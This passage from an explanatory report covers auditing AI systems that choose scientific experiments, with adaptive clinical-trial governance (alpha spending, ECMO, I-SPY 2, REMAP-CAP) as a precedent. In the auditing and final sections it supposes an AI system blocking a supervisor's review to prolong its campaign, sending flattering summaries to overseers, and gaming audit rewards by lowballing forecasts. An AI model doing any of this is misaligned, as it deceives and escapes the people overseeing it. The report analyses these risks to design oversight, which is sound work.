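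With the best α they tried, the typical error of the final estimates fell by about a third in the two-group problem and by 4% in the line-fitting problem. However, the experimenter has to choose α before seeing the data. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a different robust score and reports that it can match standard design when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong.

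Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their score only on single experiments, so using it for a campaign's continuation value would be an extrapolation. It also wouldn't help with the calibration run, because its worst case can't include outcomes to which the model gives zero probability, and the laboratory's model gives zero probability to a wrong reading after calibration. The promised gain therefore stays at 1 bit for every α above zero, and someone has to add the possibility of drift to the model.

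An audit that relies on the system's own model can penalize the experiment that would expose the model's mistake. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) considers a model that leaves out a real mechanism. One experiment measures a quantity in the model, so its EIG stays positive however often the system repeats it. Another would reveal the missing mechanism, but its EIG is zero because its results are pure noise under the model. One-step selection always repeats the first experiment, and an audit with the same model would classify the second as a sacrifice with no payoff. In the paper's alternative, the system proposes a specific change to the model and values experiments by how well they would distinguish the changed model from the current ones. The auditor's independent model could supply such changes.

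### Comparing promises with results

Once the payoff is due, the auditor compares the promised information with what the campaign delivered. The fall in the entropy of the system's own posterior is a poor measure of the information delivered. In the calibration example, the system treats every reading as certain, so the entropy falls by exactly 1 bit even if the instrument drifted.

A better measure is the logarithm of a ratio: the final probability the system gave the true answer, divided by the probability it gave that answer at the start. Computing it requires an independent check of the true answer. If the model is right, this measure averages to the expected information gain (EIG). With a 20% chance of drift, the system is certain of a wrong answer in about 9% of campaigns, so checking 30 campaigns has a 94% chance of finding at least one such error.

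Most promises are less definite, so a single shortfall proves little. Suppose the system's model assumes that the calibrated instrument is right 90% of the time, which gives a promised average of 0.531 bits. A correct reading scores 0.85 bits and a wrong one scores −2.32, so about one campaign in ten falls far short even if the model is accurate. If the instrument is actually right only 80% of the time, the average is 0.214 bits. The gap between the promised and actual averages reaches two standard errors, calculated from the system's model, after about 36 campaigns. A laboratory that runs few campaigns would have to pool results from different kinds of choices.

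The auditor has to count campaigns that end before the payoff is due. If the promised payoff is 1 bit but one campaign in ten ends straight after calibration, the average payoff is 0.9 bits. Leaving out the cancelled campaigns would hide this shortfall.

Promised payoffs can also be too high on average because the system picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose ten designs are each worth 0.5 bits, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The system will almost always pick a design with an estimate of 0.6 bits. The auditor can correct for this by re-estimating the chosen design's value with fresh simulations.

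A campaign's conclusions may be less useful outside the campaign. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse systems that learn from cases chosen for their information but must make predictions about ordinary cases. If the model is misspecified, this mismatch can make its errors worse. An auditor should therefore also test the conclusions on cases the system didn't choose.

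Developers should be careful about using audit results as a training reward, because Farquhar and colleagues' method depends on approval given before outcomes are known. A system rewarded for achieving the payoffs it predicted could also raise its score by predicting smaller ones.

### When the payoff is a longer campaign

An auditor can use the same record to identify a step whose benefit comes from keeping the campaign going. In the earlier ten-round example, the system can use its first round to remove a 10% chance that the campaign ends after each round.

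| | Calibration run | Protective step |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate EIG | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Information forgone | 0.029 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Promised later information | 1 bit | 4.5 bits |
| Experiments that repay it | A reading at the right setting | Nine ordinary rounds |
| Due | Experiment 2 | Round 10 |
| Later information if the step can't affect the chance of ending | 1 bit | 2.76 bits |

The nine rounds that make up for the protective step are ones the system would have run anyway if the campaign had continued. The last row gives a more direct test, with the chance of ending fixed at 10% whatever the system does. There, the protective step leads to 2.76 bits and starting with an ordinary round leads to 3.26, so the step's whole advantage comes from prolonging the campaign.

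Blocking one later experiment at a time would miss the protective step's dependence on later experiments. When any one of the nine rounds is blocked, taking the step still leads to 4 bits and skipping it leads to at most about 3, so every link score is zero. If the auditor blocks the last five rounds together, the step no longer has an advantage and the system drops it.

These calculations don't show whether the step is acceptable, because repairing a pump and blocking a supervisor's review can have the same effect on the total. The auditor can tell these effects apart by holding the chance of a supervisor's cancellation fixed while letting the chance of a pump failure change. This works only if the auditor's model includes the relevant effect, such as a flattering report's influence on a funder.

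The auditor also needs to check experiments that give up no immediate information. The demonstration for the funding committee yielded 0.6 bits right away, more than an ordinary experiment, so an auditor who checked only experiments that gave up information would miss it.

### What each planning method makes available

A system that plans by roll-out only has to save the simulations it has already run. A DAD network doesn't output an estimate of value, so the auditor has to run new simulations to get one. If information gain has a standard deviation of 1 bit across campaigns, estimating its average with a standard error of 0.1 bits takes 100 simulated campaigns.

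The auditor can then use Foster and colleagues' lower and upper bounds to bracket the information the policy should gain. A promised gain that exceeds the upper bound by more than sampling error is too high even if the model is right. To keep the bounds tight, Hedman and colleagues used 100,000 alternative values of the unknown in evaluation, compared with 1,023 in training. If a system retrains its network during the campaign, as Step-DAD does, the auditor should save the old version, because the promised gain was calculated on the assumption that the old network would make the later choices.

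Methods that train a value network provide an estimate directly. If the method in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* gives the reward after each experiment instead of at the end, its estimate leaves out what the system has already learned. An auditor could then get the continuation value by subtracting this estimate from that of a second value network trained only on immediate gains. But both networks learn from the same simulator, so any error in it can affect both estimates, and the auditor should still check the result under an independent model.

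If a language-model agent gives only a written reason for its choice, the auditor can ask it for a numerical forecast and a due date, then check the reason with the blocking test. A person may find it easier to compare that forecast with a later result than to judge an unfamiliar plan in advance, as experts' first reactions to AlphaGo's move 37 suggest. But Go has a clear winner, so this example is weak evidence about how well people would audit scientific campaigns.

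## Adaptive clinical trials: how sequential experiments are governed

People who run clinical trials must decide in advance how early results may change later choices, and regulators can give less weight to a trial that departs from its plan. In *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an *adaptive design* as a trial design that allows planned changes based on data from the trial's own patients.

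Such a plan is a design policy. Statisticians often choose between plans by simulating whole trials before the first patient enrols, which is campaign-level planning over a short list of options.

### What may change during a trial

The most common change is to stop a trial early. PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart-failure drug, had three planned *interim analyses*, or reviews of the data collected so far. The investigators stopped the trial after the third because the benefit had passed a limit set in advance.

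A trial can also change its size. A study of eliprodil for severe head injury grew from 400 to 450 patients after an interim analysis that pooled the outcomes of both groups. This kind of change has little or no effect on the chance of a false positive, because the analysis ignores which treatment each patient received. The FDA warns that changing the size according to the treatment's apparent benefit can more than double the false positive rate if the final test does not adjust for the change.

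Other trials change their *arms*, the groups of patients on each treatment. One vaccine trial began with three formulations and continued with one. STAMPEDE compared several prostate cancer treatments with a shared control group, and its plan let the investigators drop those that performed poorly. A plan may also narrow the criteria for enrolment, or change the odds that the next patient receives each treatment. Changing the odds in response to earlier outcomes is called *response-adaptive randomisation*.

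### An error budget for interim looks

As we saw earlier, five looks at the 5% level raise the false positive rate to about 14%. In drug trials, this rate usually includes only false claims that the drug works, and the limit is 2.5%. Two looks at the 2.5% level, one halfway through and one at the end, raise it to about 4.2%.

*Alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, treats the 2.5% as a budget for the whole trial. Before the start, the statisticians choose how much of it the trial may have used by the time a share t of the data is in. One popular choice is

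α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula gives 0.15% at the halfway point and 2.5% at the end. The table compares it with making no correction and with Stuart Pocock's 1977 method, which uses the same threshold at every look.

| Method | p-value needed halfway | p-value needed at the end | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
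| No correction | 0.025 | 0.025 | 4.2% |
| Pocock | 0.0147 | 0.0147 | 2.5% |
| Alpha spending, formula above | 0.0015 | 0.0245 | 2.5% |

After using 0.15% at the first look, the trial has 2.35% left, but the final threshold is slightly higher, at 2.45%, because the two looks share some of their false positives. Most ineffective drugs that pass the first look by luck would also pass the second.

Suppose a trial has 200 patients in each group, and 30% of control patients have recovered both at the halfway analysis and at the end. Under alpha spending, the trial can stop for success halfway only if at least 51 of the first 100 patients on the new drug have recovered. Without a correction, 44 would be enough. At the end, at least 79 of the 200 patients on the drug must have recovered, the same number as in a trial with no interim look.

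In return for this strict first threshold, the trial is shorter on average. The FDA estimates that checking the data once, halfway through, with a similar threshold reduces the expected number of patients by about 15% if the drug works as well as the designers assumed. However, a trial that stops early for success tends to overstate the drug's benefit and collects less data on side effects.

Alpha spending lets investigators move or add an interim analysis, but only for reasons unrelated to the results, such as slow enrolment. Bringing the next analysis forward because the last result was close to the threshold would raise the false-positive rate. Anytime-valid tests let investigators time analyses based on the results, but usually require stronger evidence.

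### A trial with one control patient

The best-known trial of response-adaptive randomisation was reported in 1985 by Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan. It studied extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which passes a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, in newborns with severe breathing failure. The team expected at least 80% of these babies to die on conventional treatment, so they wanted few of them to receive it.

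The researchers drew each assignment from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. If a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and if it died, they added one for the other treatment. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next ten babies all received ECMO and survived.

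All 11 babies given ECMO survived, and the one baby given conventional treatment died. After the second baby, the urn had a 23% chance of assigning none of the next ten to conventional treatment, so this lopsided split was not very unlikely.

Critics objected that one control patient couldn't show how such babies would otherwise have fared. The p-value also depended on whether the test accounted for the urn. A standard test that ignores it gives 0.083. L. J. Wei's 1988 analysis included it and gave 0.051, because if the two treatments were equally good, the urn would have put all 11 survivors on ECMO 5.1% of the time. Defenders replied that past experience already favoured ECMO and that more controls would have meant more deaths.

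The dispute led to a second trial in Boston, where the team assigned babies to ECMO or conventional treatment with equal probability until four had died on either treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived. This time, some critics objected that the team should not have randomised at all.

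A British trial reported in 1996 assigned 185 babies to either referral for ECMO or conventional treatment, with equal odds throughout. Of the 93 referred for ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 on conventional treatment. The organisers stopped recruiting early on the advice of their monitoring committee. The Michigan team had been right that ECMO was better, but it had expected only 20% or less of babies on conventional treatment to survive. The survival rate was 60% among the Boston controls and 41% among the British ones, and the Michigan team couldn't have learned from its single control patient that its estimate was too low.

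### I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP

Later trials kept response-adaptive randomisation but protected the control group. I-SPY 2, which began in 2010, tests drugs given before breast cancer surgery. It groups patients by subtype and more often assigns them the drugs that have done best in their group. A drug leaves the trial as a success when its chance of succeeding in a 300-patient confirmatory trial, as predicted by a statistical model, is at least 85%.

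Veliparib combined with carboplatin, an older chemotherapy, was one of the first to do so. In triple-negative cancers, Hope Rugo and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery in 51% of patients on the combination and 26% of controls. Only 72 patients across the eligible subtypes had received the combination. A confirmatory trial of 634 patients then tested carboplatin with and without veliparib. The rate was 53% with both drugs, 58% with carboplatin alone and 31% with neither, so veliparib had added no benefit. I-SPY 2 had correctly found a better treatment, but without a carboplatin-only arm it couldn't determine which drug was responsible, however it adapted the odds between its existing arms.

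REMAP-CAP began as a pneumonia trial in 2016 and added Covid-19 treatments in 2020. It has no fixed total number of patients. The investigators update the model at regular intervals and announce a result when the probability that a treatment is better than control passes 99%. In 2021 they reported that tocilizumab and sarilumab, two drugs that dampen the immune response, had passed this threshold. In-hospital deaths were 28% among patients assigned tocilizumab, 22% among the much smaller group assigned sarilumab, and 36% among controls.

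REMAP-CAP is close to the open-ended campaign described earlier, but each comparison within it has its own stopping rule, and people can also end a comparison for reasons outside the statistical model. In June 2020, another trial showed that a steroid reduced Covid-19 deaths. REMAP-CAP's leaders then stopped assigning patients to the no-steroid group, although their own trial's probabilities of benefit had reached only 93% and 80% for its two steroid regimens.

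### Equal allocation, Thompson-type rules and the Gittins index

None of these trials shows how much a longer planning horizon helps, because none ran a planner alongside a one-step rule. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) made that comparison by simulation in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. Their first simulated trial compares a control that works for 30% of patients with a new treatment that works for 50%. It has 148 patients, and they ran it 10,000 times under each rule.

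The greedy rule and the Gittins index work as in the bandits described earlier, and the Thompson-type rule is a softened form of Thompson sampling that starts by giving each treatment equal odds. The Gittins index assumes an endless trial. The Whittle index adapts it to a fixed number of patients, so its horizon shortens as the trial proceeds. An untested treatment has an expected success rate of 0.50, but its Whittle index is 0.86 with 80 patients left, 0.81 with 40 and 0.50 with one.

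The horizon can therefore change which treatment is chosen. Suppose one treatment has worked for one of three patients and another for five of ten. The Whittle rule picks the first when 80 patients are left, because it has been tested less, but picks the second when 40 are left.

| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Successes among 148 patients | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
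| Thompson-type | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Whittle index | 88% | 70.7 | 28% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 | – |

*Power* is the chance that the trial detects the difference between the treatments. The greedy and Whittle rules use the same beliefs and differ only in horizon, so comparing them isolates the effect of lookahead better than most of the simulations described earlier. The comparison is also much longer. Responding to results greedily gained 8.6 successes over equal allocation, about three-quarters of the total gain, and looking ahead gained another 3.0. Lookahead helped mainly by preventing early mistakes. The greedy rule abandoned the better treatment in 17% of trials, the Whittle rule in 3% and the Gittins rule in 0.4%.

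The rules that produced the most successes had low power because they gave the control treatment to so few patients, 19 on average under the Gittins rule. They also made the losing treatment look worse than it was, because a treatment that starts badly gets no more patients whose results could correct the estimate. Under the Gittins rule, the control's estimated success rate averaged 23%, when the true rate was 30%, and the new treatment's apparent benefit was 27 percentage points instead of 20.

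The Gittins and Whittle rules were maximising successes. A long-horizon planner that maximised information about the difference would keep both groups large, so this result isn't a case against long horizons in general. The horizon was also too short, because it left out everyone who falls ill after the trial. Suppose doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial detects the difference. Equal allocation then gains each future patient 0.2 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.09 successes on average. The Gittins rule gains 11 successes inside the trial, so equal allocation does better overall once there are more than about 124 future patients.

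A trial with several treatments can improve on equal allocation in both respects. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 423 patients with a control and three new treatments, only one of which was better than the control. They added a *controlled Gittins* rule, which gives the control to one patient in four and assigns the rest by the Gittins index.

| Rule | Successes among 423 patients | Power |
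|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 148.0 | 81% |
| Thompson-type | 172.2 | 88% |
| Greedy | 184.9 | 21% |
| Gittins index | 198.3 | 43% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182.1 | 93% |

The controlled rule produces 16 fewer successes than the plain Gittins rule but more than doubles the power. It assigns about 106 patients to control and most of the others to the best treatment, which makes the comparison between those two arms more precise than under equal allocation.

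Favouring patients inside the trial is easier to justify when the disease is rare, because few future patients depend on the result. In a simulated trial with four treatments and 80 patients, equal allocation had 36.0 successes and 30% power. The Whittle rule had 42.7 successes and 10% power, while the controlled Gittins rule had 38.3 successes and 35% power.

### Why trials seldom use the optimal rule

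Villar and colleagues knew of no real trial that had used a bandit design of this kind, although clinical trials have been the standard motivating example for decades. The later paper *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* makes the same point. Trials such as I-SPY 2 adjust the odds of assigning each treatment much as Thompson sampling does, which doesn't look ahead.

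Low statistical power and the assumptions behind the Gittins index are now bigger obstacles to its use than computation. Working backwards through every possible result for three treatments and 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion calculations, but the Gittins index needs only a table computed once for all treatments. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* singles out the assumptions that the trial never ends, that each patient's outcome is known before the next patient arrives, and that patients are not randomised.

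The second assumption fails in most trials. If an outcome takes six months and ten patients enrol each month, the first 60 patients enrol before any outcome is available to the rule. Without randomisation, a doctor who can predict the next assignment might hold back a sicker patient until the preferred treatment comes up.

Under any rule that changes the share of patients assigned to each treatment, a change over time can also look like a treatment effect. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and each goes to 50 of the first 100 patients. By luck, 17 recover on treatment A and 13 on treatment B, so A goes to 80 of the next 100 patients. Meanwhile general care improves, and half the new patients on each treatment recover. A then has 57 recoveries out of 130 (44%) and B has 23 out of 70 (33%). Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes the part of this gap that comes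 from better care.

People also disagree about the goal of a trial. Donald Berry, a leading advocate of Bayesian trials, has said that it is controversial even to assume that a trial should aim to treat its own patients effectively. The FDA notes that some researchers oppose changing patients' odds of getting each treatment based on inconclusive results, and doubt that doing so makes a two-arm trial much more efficient. A policy can only be optimal for a particular objective, and the interested parties haven't agreed on one for clinical trials.

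### Separating results from the people who want them

A company that has spent years on a drug has strong reasons to want its trial to continue and succeed. In the terms used earlier, it has a control incentive over whether the trial continues. The FDA's guidance leaves that incentive in place but limits what the company can know and decide during the trial.

The team first writes down the adaptations, including the number and timing of interim looks and the exact rule for each change. If the plan has a binding rule to stop when success looks unlikely and the company continues anyway, the FDA will probably treat the trial as failed, whatever the final result. The rule can instead be advisory, but then the final threshold must be as strict as it would be without the rule.

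When a design is too complex to analyze with a formula, the team simulates the trial to estimate its *operating characteristics*, such as its power, average size and false positive rate. The FDA gives the example of a cancer for which doctors expect between 75% and 99% of untreated patients to die within two years. The team could simulate an ineffective drug at six death rates across that range. With 100,000 simulated trials at each rate, the estimated false positive rate is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. If only 50% of untreated patients die in the real trial, the death rate is outside the simulated range and the team has to run more simulations.

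The FDA recommends that, while a trial is running, only independent experts who need the comparative results see them. A doctor who learns of a disappointing early result may make less effort to keep patients in the trial, and no later analysis can correct for that. The size of the trial can also reveal the result. If the plan is to enlarge the trial when the benefit looks small, anyone who knows the rule and the new size can estimate the benefit seen so far.

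An independent *data monitoring committee* reviews the interim data and can recommend stopping the trial. Its main duty is to protect the patients and the integrity of the trial. This committee or a separate one may also apply the adaptation rule, but neither should search the results for new changes to make. The statisticians who prepare the committee's reports work apart from the people who run the trial, so the committee doesn't depend on the sponsoring company's account of the trial's progress. If the company ignores a warning, the FDA or an ethics board can halt the trial.

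### The rules as of October 2026

The FDA's guidance on adaptive trials is *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019), which the agency still listed as final in September 2026. Its recommendations don't bind companies or the FDA.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry write common guidelines, endorsed a draft international version, E20 *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in June 2025. The FDA published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) and marked it "not for implementation". Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies broadly welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than an ordinary one.

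E20 still appears to be a draft. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, an account by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, names a different guideline as the one the ICH finalized in June 2026. The ICH next meets on 17 and 18 November.

The FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is also a draft. It appeared in January and covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a posterior probability. According to the FDA's summary, it includes advice on borrowing data from earlier trials and choosing success criteria. The final 2019 guidance already accepts that, when a trial uses an informative prior, Bayesian measures of performance are more informative than the false positive rate. A system that chooses experiments by EIG also depends on its prior, so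 the Bayesian part of the rules is the most relevant to it.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a June draft that would allow some flexibility over the 2.5% threshold and more often accept a single trial with supporting evidence in place of two trials.

### Applying the precedent to AI-chosen experiments

Much of this could apply directly to a laboratory run by an AI system. Its operators could write down which settings the system may change, how many experiments it may run, and how much of an error budget each hypothesis test may use. They could also give someone outside the project authority to stop the campaign.

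That authority would need its own source of information. A monitoring committee gets its data from independent statisticians, while the supervisor of an AI system may see only the system's own summary. A system with a campaign-level objective could gain by making that summary flattering. Sending the raw records straight to the supervisor would prevent it from influencing the decision this way.

Keeping results from the interested party is harder to copy for an AI system that chooses experiments. A drug company can run an adaptive trial without seeing the interim results because an independent group applies the rule, but the AI system has to see each result to choose the next experiment. Its operators can still keep it from learning how close the campaign is to being stopped and from taking any action that affects that decision.

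The biggest difference is the number of options. In a trial with four treatments and a few interim looks, a statistician can list and simulate the options. ARIA's alloy test had 40 adjustable quantities, and some language-model systems generate new hypotheses as they run. Uncertainty about the world also increases the number of simulations needed. The cancer example needed only six scenarios because just one quantity was uncertain. Five such quantities with six values each would need 7,776 scenarios, or about 778 million simulated campaigns at 100,000 per scenario.

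A large menu of possible experiments doesn't always rule out simulation, though. Foster and colleagues' source-finding network can place its sensor anywhere on a plane, yet it trained on 100 million simulated campaigns. Its weights are fixed after training, so operators could test it much as a statistician tests a trial design. Testing is slower if the network is retrained during a campaign, because each simulated campaign has to include the retraining. Simulation fails when nobody has a model of what the experiments might reveal, as is usually the case when a language-model system explores something new.

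Trials that last for years suggest a partial answer for such systems. STAMPEDE's organisers considered adding an unplanned treatment through a formal protocol amendment, and I-SPY 2 was designed from the start to let new drugs enter. In a laboratory, the system could choose freely among experiments that people had already approved, while any new kind of experiment would wait for review. This would slow the system most when it proposed something original. Reviewers would also need to keep up with the system. A committee that meets twice a year suits a trial with interim analyses every six months, but Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments per attempt in the alloy test.
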